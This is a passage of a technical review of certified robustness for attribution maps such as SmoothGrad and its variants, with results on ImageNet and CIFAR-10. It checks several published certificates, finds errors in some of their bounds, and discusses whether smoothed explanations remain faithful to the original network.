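The sparsified map need not be the gradient of any function. If a map is the gradient of a smooth function, entry 1 changes with x₂ at the same rate as entry 2 changes with x₁, because both rates are the same mixed second derivative. Take f(x) = x₁²/2 + x₂, whose gradient is (x₁, 1). With τ = 1/2, feature 1 gets the vote when |x₁| exceeds 1, and feature 2 gets it otherwise. Both averages therefore depend only on x₁, so entry 2 changes with x₁ but entry 1 does not change with x₂, and the map cannot be a gradient.

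The two maps can also rank features in opposite orders. Let f(x) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂), which rises steadily with feature 1 and oscillates with feature 2. With σ = 0.05, SmoothGrad gives feature 1 a slope of 1 and feature 2 a slope between −0.22 and 0.22. But in 87% of the noisy copies, the slope for feature 2 is greater than 1 in absolute value. Sparsified SmoothGrad therefore gives feature 2 a score of 0.87 and feature 1 a score of 0.13. With exact averages, the certificate guarantees this order for all input changes up to 0.057, slightly more than σ.

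The certificate therefore guarantees only the ranking produced by the vote, and the voted map is not the gradient of f_σ. For that gradient, the only guarantees are the Lipschitz bounds given earlier.

### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For ImageNet, Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 validation images with a pretrained ResNet-50, using ρ = 0.03 and setting K to one fifth of the number of entries. They obtained nontrivial certificates for Sparsified SmoothGrad. However, their curves show the 60th percentile of the 64 certificates, so most of the images had a smaller certificate than the plotted value.

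The bigger limitation is that ρ is small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a ρ of 0.03 covers a change of about 8 levels out of 255 in one colour value of one pixel, or a change of one level in each of 58 of the image's 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8 levels, as in the attacks described earlier, moves the image about 400 times as far.

Levine and colleagues tested the maps against larger changes by attacking 144 CIFAR-10 images. Their attack followed the gradient from random starting points and shortened any step that would have changed the predicted class. The relaxed version, with τ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, kept significantly more of its top quarter of entries than SmoothGrad did. It did about as well as SmoothGrad-Squared with the same number of noisy copies.

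The tie with SmoothGrad-Squared, which has practically no certificate, means the certificates are a poor guide to which map better resists real attacks. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate appears loose for changes this large. The attack may also have been weaker than possible, because the attacker worked on a separately trained network with softplus units and used only 512 copies to attack maps averaged over 8,192.

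### A certificate from differential privacy

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, obtained a certificate by a different route. Differential privacy is a way of publishing results from personal data. It adds enough noise that the output would have had nearly the same distribution if one person's data had been different. Liu and colleagues use the same reasoning for an image and a slightly altered copy. They measure how far apart two distributions P and Q are with the Rényi divergence of order α,

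D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

which is zero if P and Q are equal.

Their method, Rényi-Robust-Smooth, also averages ranks. For each noisy copy, it replaces the highest entry of the saliency map with a score v₁, the second highest with v₂, and so on. The scores never increase from one rank to the next, and they add up to one. If the top fraction τ of entries share the same score and the rest get zero, the method reduces to Sparsified SmoothGrad, up to a constant factor. Liu and colleagues instead let the scores fall gradually.

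For Gaussian noise and an attack of Euclidean length L, the guarantee works like this:

1. The distributions of the noisy original and the noisy altered image have a divergence of at most αL²/(2σ²).
2. Processing the noisy images further cannot increase the divergence. Since the scores add up to one, the averaged map is itself a probability distribution over features. One can sample from it by drawing a noisy copy, picking a rank with probability equal to its score, and reporting the feature at that rank. The limit from step 1 therefore applies to the maps too.
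3. Liu and colleagues calculate the smallest divergence at which k₀ features could leave the top K. If the limit is lower than that, fewer than k₀ features can leave.

Suppose the k₀ lowest features in the top K all score a, and the k₀ features just below the cut all score b. For α close to 1, the divergence in step 3 is about −ln(1 − k₀(√a − √b)²). This grows as the gap between a and b widens, so the certificate then holds against a larger attack.

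For Euclidean attacks, this certificate can be weaker than that of Levine and colleagues. Suppose a sparsified map has τd = K, σ = 0.2 and exact averages. Suppose also that the lowest tenth of the top K entries average 0.6, and the same number of entries just below the cut average 0.4. The pairwise rule then guarantees 90% overlap for changes up to 0.051, while the Rényi formula guarantees it only up to 0.013.

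### Changes to every pixel

Liu and colleagues report their advantage for other kinds of attack. They use Laplace noise if the attacker's budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. If it limits the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ norm), they use noise with a flatter top and thinner tails than a Gaussian. A small ℓ∞ change can alter every pixel, so in an image with d values its Euclidean length can be √d times as large, or 388 times for a photograph with 150,528 values. Converting the bound of Levine and colleagues to this norm weakens it by that factor, which leaves practically no guarantee.

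With σ = 0.1, Liu and colleagues calculated much higher guarantees and compared them with the overlap under an actual attack:

| Largest change to any value | Guaranteed overlap | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.2% | 67.4% |
| 0.03 | 50.8% | 65.6% |
| 0.04 | 27.1% | 62.8% |

These guarantees do not hold. The lemma behind them covers the divergence for a change to only one input value, but with independent noise the divergences of all the values add up. For the noise used in the experiments, the divergence is 0.17 when one value moves by 0.03 and about 25,000 when all 150,528 values move by that amount. The Euclidean guarantee does not have this problem because its formula already adds up the squared changes.

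The earlier brightness model is a counterexample, because changing every value by one level out of 255 can move its map from the right half to the left, even with smoothing. If K is half the number of values, and the map gives the top K equal scores and the rest zero, the top K fills the right half before the change and the left half after it, so the overlap is zero. The formula of Liu and colleagues would guarantee an overlap of about 98%.

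*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed to this problem for predictions. It proved that with independent noise on every input value, the largest ℓ∞ change one can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values. The bound covers the family of noise that Liu and colleagues use. For σ = 0.1, 150,528 values, and vote shares of 99% for the winning class and 1% for the runner-up, it limits the certificate to 0.0022, about half a step on the 0–255 pixel scale. The proof uses a classifier that looks only at the sum of the input values, much like the brightness model. Summing the values averages out the noise, whatever its shape, but not a change that moves every value in the same direction.

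At about the same time, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved a similar limit in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. For any noise distribution that protects all base classifiers, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels, so in large enough images the noise obscures the picture.

### Attack and accuracy tests

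The experiments by Liu and colleagues do not depend on the faulty bound. They used a VGG-16 network and photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. The attack changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 256. With 50 noisy copies, Rényi-Robust-Smooth kept about 10% more of its top-ranked pixels than Sparsified SmoothGrad. The abstract of the journal version of *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* reports a gain of about 12%.

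The advantage was largest with few samples. With five copies, the overlap was 51%, compared with 22% for Sparsified SmoothGrad. With 30 copies, it was 66% compared with 57%. Ties probably explain much of this difference. With five copies, each entry of a sparsified map can take only six values, so a very large number of pixels tie and are ranked arbitrarily. Scores that fall gradually with rank produce far fewer ties. Liu and colleagues optimised the attack against the plain saliency map, then applied both smoothed methods to the altered images. An attack optimised directly against either method could do more damage.

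They measured accuracy by how many of the top-ranked pixels fell inside the box around the object. Rényi-Robust-Smooth scored higher than Sparsified SmoothGrad, even when they used the sum of the noisy maps to break Sparsified SmoothGrad's ties. However, the plotted scores for all methods lay between about 0.69 and 0.725, except for Sparsified SmoothGrad's scores for fewer than ten pixels, which were much lower. A map can also score well on this test by highlighting the object, even if the network didn't rely on it.

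## Certificates for single pixels and for other explanation methods

Levine and colleagues and Liu and colleagues summarise the stability of an attribution map with one number per image, the share of its top-ranked pixels guaranteed to stay top-ranked under attack. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* criticises this practice because the number doesn't show which pixels are safe and a few unstable pixels can lower it. The criticism applies more to the reporting than to the mathematics, because the pairwise rule of Levine and colleagues also identifies individual pixels that must stay in the top K, though they used it only to compute the share.

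### A vote on every pixel

The vote in Sparsified SmoothGrad uses only the finished maps, so the pixel-level method extends it to any attribution method. The method labels the top K% of pixels in each noisy copy's map "important" and the rest "unimportant". It also adds a threshold t, and certifies a pixel with a label if that label's share of the votes is reliably above t. Otherwise it abstains and shows the pixel in grey.

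A map with two labels has the same form as the output of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car and so on. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, had already extended randomized smoothing to such networks. Treating each complete labelling of an image as one class would not work, since a single unstable pixel could prevent any labelling from winning a majority. They therefore let every pixel vote separately and abstain on the unstable ones. All certified pixels share the radius

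R = σΦ⁻¹(t).

With σ = 0.15 and t = 0.75, the radius is 0.10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this radius covers changing one colour value by about 26 levels out of 255, or changing about 650 values by one level each.

Fischer and colleagues prove that, with the network, σ and K fixed, no certified pixel can switch between important and unimportant when the image changes by up to R. This is slightly weaker than their statement that a certified pixel keeps its label in the thresholded map for every such change. A pixel with a true vote share of 0.76 could drop to 0.52 after a change of length 0.10, and the method would then abstain on it, although the opposite label still can't win a majority.

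### The correction for many pixels

The true vote shares are unknown, so the method runs a statistical test for each pixel. It computes the probability of the observed votes if the true share were only t, and certifies the pixel if that probability is small enough. A 224 by 224 image requires 50,176 such tests. If each had a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying a pixel, there would be up to 50 errors per image on average.

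The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error by the number of tests, so the chance of any wrongly certified pixel in the whole map is at most 0.1%, even though all the tests use the same noisy copies. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), earlier work by the same group, uses this correction. Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which sorts the pixels by the strength of their evidence and relaxes the requirement slightly after each pixel that passes.

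The correction makes the test much stricter than the threshold t = 0.75 by itself. With 100 noisy copies, a pixel would need 89 matching votes if tested alone and 96 with the Bonferroni correction. The Holm correction would lower the 96 to 95 if nine tenths of the pixels had already passed. With the 8,192 copies that Levine and colleagues used, about 78% of the votes would be enough.

This also explains why no method certified any pixels at t = 0.95. If the true share were only 0.95, all 100 copies would still agree with probability 0.6%, which is above the allowed 0.1%, so even a unanimous vote can't certify a single pixel. Certifying a whole image would need at least 346 copies.

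### Twelve explanation methods compared

The team compared twelve methods on five networks: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 ImageNet photographs, drawn at random from those that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence. By default they used 100 noisy copies, σ = 0.15 and t = 0.75, with 99.9% confidence. The methods belong to three families:

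- Five pass information backwards through the network: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).
- Five weight the activations inside the network: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM.
- Two cover parts of the image and record how the score responds. Occlusion slides a window over the image, while RISE applies thousands of random masks.

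The team computed each map at the input and at the network's last spatial layer, then enlarged the coarser last-layer maps to the size of the image.

At the input, RISE had the highest share of certified pixels at every radius, followed by LRP. The other four backward methods had almost none. The team attributes this to those methods' dependence on the size of the input values, but that can't explain the result for the plain gradient, which isn't multiplied by the input. Rapid changes in the gradient are a more likely cause, and the requirement of 96 votes out of 100 amplifies their effect. SmoothGrad was not among the twelve methods tested.

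The share of certified pixels is a poor measure of quality because it also counts pixels certified as unimportant. Suppose a method ranks the pixels at random and K is 5. Every pixel is unimportant in 95% of the maps, and about 44% of the pixels would get the required 96 votes. The certificate would be correct, since the expected vote is the same for every image, but the map would contain no information.

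Similarly, at the last layer of ResNet-18, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, so they had the highest certified shares. To test whether certified pixels were in the right place, the team arranged photographs of four different classes in a square and measured how many of the pixels certified as important fell in the correct photograph. The grid patterns scored about the same as chance.

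At the input, LRP, RISE and Occlusion scored close to perfect on this test with K = 10. The plain gradient scored highest at a radius of 0.10, but that score covers only the very few pixels it could certify. CAM and Grad-CAM were nearly perfect at the last layer with K = 10, while activation-based methods did worse than chance at the input and poorly on the vision transformer.

The team tested faithfulness by deleting the pixels certified as important, starting with the highest-ranked, and measuring the network's confidence in the original class. At the input, confidence fell fastest when they deleted the pixels certified for LRP and RISE, and fell least with those for Grad-CAM. At the last layer, the certified pixels formed uninformative grid patterns, but deleting them also changed the prediction, probably because holes in a regular pattern damage the whole picture. Those maps would therefore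 have seemed faithful if the team had used only the deletion test.

Overall, the team recommends RISE and LRP. However, RISE takes a lot of computation. The team used 6,000 masks per map, so 100 noisy copies of one photograph require 600,000 evaluations of the network. The masks also start as 6 by 6 grids, which makes RISE's maps coarse, and the team found that coarser maps were generally more robust.

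### A bound on the direction of the map

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, keep the sizes of the attributions. They average an attribution map over noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, and bound the cosine similarity between the averaged maps before and after an attack.

If an attack moves the image by ε, the ball moves with it, and the averages differ only because of the regions that belong to one ball but not the other. Let V_U be the combined volume of those regions and V_S the volume of one ball. If no individual map is longer than M, the average changes by at most

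A = M·V_U/V_S.

Writing h for the original average, Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine similarity is at least

‖h‖/√(‖h‖² + A²).

The correct minimum is √(1 − A²/‖h‖²), which exists only if A is smaller than ‖h‖; otherwise the map could reverse completely. The previous minimum assumes that the change is always perpendicular to h, but a change that points partly against h turns the map further.

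The function |x| is a counterexample to the published bound. Its slope is always −1 or 1, so M = 1. With r = 1, the average slope is −0.1 at x = −0.1 and 0.1 at x = 0.1, so the cosine similarity is −1. V_U/V_S is 0.2, so the published formula would guarantee a similarity of at least 0.45.

The corrected theorem gives no guarantee in any of the settings for which Wang and Kong list values. They tested r up to 3.5 and attacks of length 0.5 or more. In high dimensions, balls barely overlap even after a slight shift. For MNIST digits with 784 pixels, the overlap is at most 4.5%, which makes A at least 1.9M, while h is never longer than M. The published formula can't exceed 0.46 for MNIST in these settings, although Wang and Kong report values up to 0.64. For ImageNet photographs, the balls practically don't overlap.

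SmoothGrad has the same limitation. In d dimensions, uniform noise from a ball of radius r behaves much like Gaussian noise with standard deviation r/√d, which is 0.009 for a photograph with r = 3.5. If h is half as long as M, the corrected bound covers only attacks shorter than about 0.64 times this standard deviation. For such attacks, with the network and r fixed, it guarantees a positive minimum cosine similarity between the averaged maps of the original and attacked images.

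In each MNIST setting, Wang and Kong ran 200,000 attacks, 20 per image, and found no violation of their bound. However, the attacks may not have come close to the worst case. In their CIFAR-10 tests, uniform smoothing helped a normally trained network somewhat, raising the top-K overlap after an attack from 0.34 to 0.39 for saliency maps and from 0.47 to 0.53 for Integrated Gradients. For a network trained with IG-NORM, the overlap for saliency maps fell from 0.66 to 0.63.

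### Adding features to an explanation

The certificates above concern changes in the map when the image changes. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) ask instead whether the highlighted features are enough to determine the prediction, with the image and the explanation held fixed. In one of their examples, a vision transformer recognised a goldfish from the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, but revealing one more patch changed the prediction to an axolotl.

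Gaussian noise is unsuitable here because adding noise to a mask gives hidden features nonzero values, which leaks information about them. Xue and colleagues instead smooth the classifier by randomly dropping features, keeping each one with probability λ, and averaging the class probabilities. Their certificate follows in three steps:

1. Revealing one more feature can affect the classifier only in the copies that keep that feature, which are a share λ of all copies.
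2. Each averaged class probability therefore changes by at most λ per added feature.
3. In the worst case, the winning class loses λ and the runner-up gains λ for every added feature. The winner stays ahead as long as the number of added features is smaller than the gap between the two classes divided by 2λ.

With a gap of 0.6 and λ = 1/8, the limit is 2.4, so one can reveal any two additional features. For a fixed image and a fixed set of selected features, revealing more features, up to the limit, is guaranteed not to change the smoothed classifier's prediction. A similar result covers removing unselected features from the full image.

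The argument doesn't require features to be dropped independently, so Xue and colleagues could construct a set of 64 masks in which every feature appears with exactly the right frequency. Averaging over these masks gives the smoothed classifier exactly, so this certificate needs no correction for sampling error.

The gap can't exceed 1, so the certificate covers at most 1/(2λ) features. Covering four features would require dropping at least seven eighths of the image on average, which hurts accuracy, especially for ResNet-50. The certificates also seem conservative. When Xue and colleagues searched for additions to the explanations that would change the prediction, it often stayed the same with additions covering up to half of the image.

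Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, replace the worst case with an average. Their stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same when one adds a random set of up to r features to the selected ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, testing 738 random additions on the original classifier, without smoothing, estimates this rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many features there are. The guarantee applies to a fixed image, set of selected features and classifier, and covers only the share of random additions that preserve the prediction.

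An explanation can have a high stability rate and still have a serious weakness. Jin and colleagues divide images into 196 patches and select 49. If adding one particular patch from the other 147 always changed the prediction, a random addition of up to ten patches would leave it out about 93% of the time, but an adversary would add it every time. Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate of "hard" stability when every sampled addition preserves the prediction. This certificate shows only that harmful additions are probably rare, so some may still exist.

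They also studied mild smoothing with λ of at least 0.5, which is too weak to certify more than one added feature. It often improved the stability rate with little loss of accuracy. Randomly dropping features multiplies an effect that requires m features together by λᵐ, so it weakens complicated interactions most, much as Gaussian smoothing most weakens high-frequency variation. Their theorem on this effect assumes a fixed distance to the decision boundary, but smoothing can also shrink that distance and cancel the gain in stability.

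On vision models, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods, and all of them beat a random selection. The differences were less clear for RoBERTa, a language model. Xue and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with SHAP tending to need the fewest features for a stable explanation and the plain gradient the most, although they don't consider the differences decisive.

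### Finding the words an attacker changed

Some classifiers defend against attacks by voting over random subsets of their features. For example, a text classifier can label many random subsets, each containing a fifth of the words, and return the most common label. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) reuses these votes to explain the classifier's prediction. A word's score is the share of the subsets containing it that voted for the predicted label, divided by the number of words in the text. The scores add up to the label's share of all the votes and rank the words in the same order as a version of Shapley values that Wang and Jia define for these classifiers. The extra computation takes about 0.03 seconds.

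Their certificate addresses the reverse of an attribution attack. The attacker changes a few words to flip the prediction while trying to keep those words from standing out in the explanation. For a fixed base classifier and subset size, the certificate guarantees that if changing up to T words flips the prediction, at least a calculated number of the changed words will be among the e highest-scored words.

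The reason is that changing a word affects only the votes of subsets that contain it. Suppose there are two labels, A leads B by 65% to 35%, and each subset holds a fifth of the words. To make B win by changing one word, the attacker must switch at least 15% of all subsets from A to B. The word appears in only 20% of subsets, so at least three quarters of those must now vote for B. The average for all words is only about half, so the changed word scores unusually high. With more than two labels, B could also win without gaining votes if A's votes scattered among the other labels, and Wang and Jia's intuition for their proof doesn't cover that case.

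In an attack on IMDb film reviews, deleting the 10% of words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest changed the label in 98% of cases, against 84.5% for Shapley values. The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP because Wang and Jia computed the Shapley values for the base classifier to save time but tested the deletions on the voting classifier. The certified share of detected words rises when the explanation reports more words and falls when the attacker may change more words.

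### Changing the dataset instead of the input

The same voting scheme can certify explanations of a network's internal parts. A circuit is a small part of a network that is supposed to carry out one task, such as recognising crocodiles, and researchers find it using a set of example inputs. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeatedly delete random examples and search for the circuit again, then take a vote across the results for each component. If the network and the search algorithm stay fixed, adding, removing or replacing up to r examples cannot move a certified component into or out of the circuit.

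In their main vision experiments, r is 1. As with pixels, a certified component can still become an abstention, because the threshold is 0.95 and one edit can lower a component's share of the votes from 0.95 to 0.55. On ImageNet, the best certified circuits of a ResNet-101 classified 95% of images correctly with a third of the components, while ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the components.

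### Why the guarantees have no common scale

These certificates measure distance differently, so a larger certified radius doesn't make one stronger than another. Blanking a white patch of 28 by 28 pixels moves a colour photograph by 48.5, nearly 500 times the pixel-level radius of 0.10, but Xue and colleagues count it as a change to one feature. Changing one colour value by a single level is well within the pixel-level radius but outside their certificate, which covers only hiding or revealing features.

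The same pair of maps can also score high on one certified quantity and low on another. Suppose half of a map's entries are 1.01 and the rest are 1.00, and an attack swaps the two halves. The cosine similarity between the original and attacked maps is 0.99995, but their highest-valued halves have no pixels in common. Conversely, if one entry is 2 and the other 99 are 1, raising the 2 to 100 keeps the same pixel on top but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.29.

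Stability of the prediction is also a separate property. An explanation that selects every feature is perfectly stable under the definition of Xue and colleagues, because there are no more features to add. A map that is the same for every image gets a perfect pixel-level certificate, but the pixels it highlights may not be enough to produce the prediction. EnsembleSHAP's certificate applies only when the prediction changes, whereas an attribution attack by definition leaves it unchanged, so no single attack could test both kinds of guarantee.

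## Whether the smoothed explanation still describes the original model

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of f_σ, but in most applications the base model f makes the prediction. If the two models behave differently around an input, a SmoothGrad map can describe f_σ accurately but misdescribe f.

In extreme cases, f and f_σ can classify the same point differently. Let x be a single feature, and let f be 1 within 0.01 of some point and 0 everywhere else, as if a network had memorised one training example. With σ = 0.1, only 8% of the noisy copies of that point land within 0.01 of it, so f_σ outputs 0.08 there. With a threshold of one half, f classifies the point as positive and f_σ classifies it as negative. The gradient of f_σ describes how a score near zero varies, which does not explain the positive classification by f. (Averaging sampled gradients would miss the jumps in f, but making the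 edges steep instead of vertical avoids this and barely changes the numbers.) If f has two features and is 1 only within 0.01 of a point in the plane, f_σ falls to 0.005 at that point.

A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer raised this objection to the β-smoothing of Dombrowski and colleagues, asking how one could argue that the map "is still explaining the original network" when its activations have changed. The team answered with pixel flipping, a test that blanks out pixels in order of their ranking in the map and measures how fast the network's confidence falls. The smoothed maps did better than the unsmoothed ones. A β of about 1 improved both robustness and performance on this test, while a β far below 1 made the maps provably more robust but worse at the test.

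The reply answers part of the objection, because a ranking that predicts how the original network responds to missing pixels describes that network. But blanking out many pixels is a large change, and f's gradient describes only tiny changes, so a map can predict the effect of blanking well and still be wrong about the gradient.

### How far the noisy copies are from the image

Noise of 15% of the pixel range can move an image far, because the length of the noise vector grows with the number of features. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and σ = 0.15, the typical length is σ√d = 0.15 × 388, or about 58, and practically all noisy copies lie between 57.5 and 59 units from the photograph. The attack of 8 levels out of 255 on every value moved the image by only 12. Replacing the photograph with a uniform grey would move it by 97, if its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25.

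The average is therefore not local in Euclidean distance. If f outputs a probability, replacing it with any other classifier inside a ball of radius 57 around the photograph would almost never change the SmoothGrad map. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) understates the difference when it describes SmoothGrad's attributions as slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient.

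The map becomes wrong when the network responds differently to noisy images than to clean ones, as networks trained only on clean images often do. Distance alone doesn't cause this. In any fixed direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.15, and if the score depends on just a few directions, noise in the others has no effect. A linear model has the same gradient at any distance.

General bounds on the difference between the gradients of f and f_σ are too weak to show whether the smoothed explanation still describes the original model. *GRZO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models, derives two. If the gradient of f has a Lipschitz constant L, the two gradients differ by at most Lσ√d. If the Hessian has a Lipschitz constant M, they differ by at most Mσ²d/2. For the photograph, these bounds are 58L and about 1,700M. If neither gradient is longer than G, they can't differ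 by more than 2G anyway, so the first bound is informative only if L is below 0.034G, which excludes ReLU networks because their L is infinite.

### Agreement between retrained networks

In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) studied a different kind of stability, which is whether a map stays similar after retraining the network on other data. They bound how much one training example can affect the map. SmoothGrad's bound is the plain gradient's bound multiplied by (a/σ)^q, where a depends on the network's weights and q, a number between 0 and 1, depends on the training procedure. SmoothGrad's bound is therefore lower only when σ exceeds a. If q is one half, quadrupling σ halves the bound.

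They also bound the fidelity error, defined as the distance between the smoothed map and the plain gradient. Like the first bound above, this one is proportional to σ√d. It also requires smooth activations. For max(0, x), which is not smooth at zero, the plain slope just above zero is 1 and the smoothed slope is about 0.5, even if σ is tiny.

The team trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs. They also compared networks with different training recipes or designs, including Swin-T, a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional network. They smoothed the maps using 100 samples and noise of 15% of the pixel range. The table shows how well the networks' maps agree before and after smoothing, by two measures. Overlap is the number of pixels in both top-500 lists divided by the number in either, and structural similarity compares the visual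 patterns.

| Networks compared | Overlap | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, different training images | 0.061 → 0.122 | 0.163 → 0.227 |
| Two ResNet-50s, different training recipes | 0.050 → 0.092 | 0.150 → 0.179 |
| ResNet-50 and Swin-T | 0.025 → 0.068 | 0.095 → 0.140 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.047 → 0.100 | 0.201 → 0.201 |

Smoothing at least roughly doubled the overlap, but the maps still differed on most pixels. At an overlap of 0.122, the two lists shared only about 109 of their 500 pixels.

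The fidelity error rose steadily with σ on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which was almost inevitable. Smoothing damps every wave in the score more strongly as σ grows, so the squared distance from the plain gradient, averaged over all possible inputs, can only increase. The error measures how much smoothing removes, but not whether the removed part mattered.

Greater agreement between networks' maps is not always an advantage either, because accurate maps should differ if the networks rely on different pixels. Ye and Farnia therefore recommend choosing σ to suit the purpose. Someone investigating why one network misclassified an image needs a map that is faithful to that network, while someone using networks to discover patterns in the data needs results that persist after retraining.

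### Measuring the gap by lost detail

In their study of the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues describe SmoothGrad as explaining a surrogate, a substitute model without the original's high frequencies. They define the explanation gap as the squared distance between the two models' gradients, summed over the inputs. The surrogate is only implicit in many explanation methods, so they measured a proxy for the gap by comparing each map's average spatial frequency, a measure of how fine-grained it is, with that of the plain gradient.

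On 1,000 images per network, SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency by 27% for a small convolutional network with ReLUs. The reduction was about 3% for the same design trained with softplus units, 6% for ResNet-50, and less than 1% for the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

This stand-in is a poor measure of faithfulness because it measures how detailed a map is but not which pixels it highlights. A map and its mirror image have the same average frequency, so the gap between them would be zero even if one highlighted the dog and the other the empty half of the picture. The small gap for ViT-B/16 therefore doesn't mean that SmoothGrad left its map unchanged. Since SmoothGrad's surrogate is known, the team could have compared the surrogate's gradient directly with the original model's.

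The softplus result is more useful. The softplus network's plain gradient was less grainy than the ReLU network's SmoothGrad map (0.202 against 0.286 on the team's scale). A plain gradient also has no explanation gap, because it describes the network that makes the prediction.

### Other ways to smooth

Some of the difference between f and f_σ comes from noisy pixel values that no real image could contain. AdaptGrad, by Zhou and colleagues, is meant to fix this by giving each pixel its own noise level. When pixel values are spread evenly over the allowed range, it reduces the share of invalid values from 16% to 1.4%.

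In tests on three ImageNet networks, AdaptGrad's maps were slightly more concentrated on a few pixels. On VGG-16, its sparseness score was 0.561, compared with 0.533 for SmoothGrad and 0.542 for the plain gradient. In two other checks on handwritten digits, AdaptGrad's scores were closer to the plain gradient's than SmoothGrad's were. None of these measures tests whether a map predicts how the network behaves, so a sparse map could still be wrong.

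AdaptGrad also does little to reduce the distance between an image and its noisy copies. If a photograph's values are spread evenly over the range, the copies still lie about 50 units away. They contain only plausible pixel values but don't look like photographs the network has seen. Clipping noisy values to the valid range has the same limitation. It also breaks the link to a smoothed model, unless the derivative of every clipped value is set to zero.

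Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, replace the average with an optimisation. Their surrogate is the Moreau envelope,

f^s(x) = min over z of [f(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2s)],

which searches for a low score near x and charges a penalty for moving away. A larger s makes moving cheaper. If z* is the best point, the gradient of the envelope at x is

∇f(z*) = (x − z*)/s.

The MoreauGrad map is therefore the base model's gradient at one nearby input, z*. If no gradient of f is longer than G, z* lies within sG of x. A user can look at z* and check how f classifies it, but can't check every input in an average over infinitely many noisy copies.

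The stability guarantee requires that adding λ‖x‖²/2 to f make it convex for some λ below 1/s. The map's Lipschitz constant is then at most 1/min(s, 1/λ − s). A ReLU network can fail this condition because it can have kinks that point upwards, like the one in −|x|, which no λ makes convex. Zhang and Farnia prove that Gaussian smoothing solves this problem, because if f has Lipschitz constant L, then f_σ satisfies the condition with λ = L/σ. But the map then shows the gradient of f_σ at z*, so it again describes the smoothed model rather than the original.

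In experiments, MoreauGrad's maps were more robust to attacks than those of the other methods tested. But they also differed from the plain gradient about as much as SmoothGrad's did, so replacing SmoothGrad's averaging didn't avoid the trade-off between robustness and faithfulness to the original model.

### Tests on vision transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on ResNet-50 and seven vision transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows some of the results for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, in that order. Sensitivity measures how much the map changes under small random changes to the image, so lower is better. The second measure is the share of the map that falls inside the object's outline. The faithfulness estimate is the correlation between a map's scores and the changes in the network's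 output when pixels are removed, so higher is better.

| Network | Sensitivity | Share on the object | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.770 → 0.242 | 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.138 → 0.107 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.692 → 0.699 | 0.30 → 0.40 | −0.050 → −0.034 |
| Swin-B | 1.240 → 0.638 | 0.29 → 0.37 | 0.159 → 0.030 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.892 → 0.254 | 0.32 → 0.43 | 0.228 → −0.269 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.123 → 0.500 | 0.28 → 0.38 | 0.307 → −0.328 |
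| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.787 → 0.270 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.114 → 0.132 |

SmoothGrad was steadier on all eight networks and usually placed more of the map on the object. On ViT-B/16, the share of the map on the object rose by a third, so smoothing changed the map even though Mehrpanah and colleagues measured almost no gap for that type of network.

The faithfulness estimate fell on six of the eight networks, and on PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S it changed from clearly positive to clearly negative. We would expect this if f_σ behaves differently from f on those networks. However, the evidence is weak because Nishankar and colleagues found no significant difference in faithfulness between the methods overall after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and they used only one random seed.

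*DAVE* reports a less favourable result for SmoothGrad on localisation. In a test with several pictures arranged in a grid, SmoothGrad scored 34.3% on a ViT-B network, compared with 32.7% for gradient times input. The difference was also below two percentage points on three other transformers. The DAVE method scored between 51% and 66%.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) supports moderate smoothing. With 50 samples and σ at 10% of the pixel range, a setting tuned for faithfulness, SmoothGrad improved the pixel-flipping score from 5.91 to 5.19 (lower is better) and halved the map's sensitivity. A version of layer-wise relevance propagation had a still better pixel-flipping score of 4.43.

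### Choosing σ

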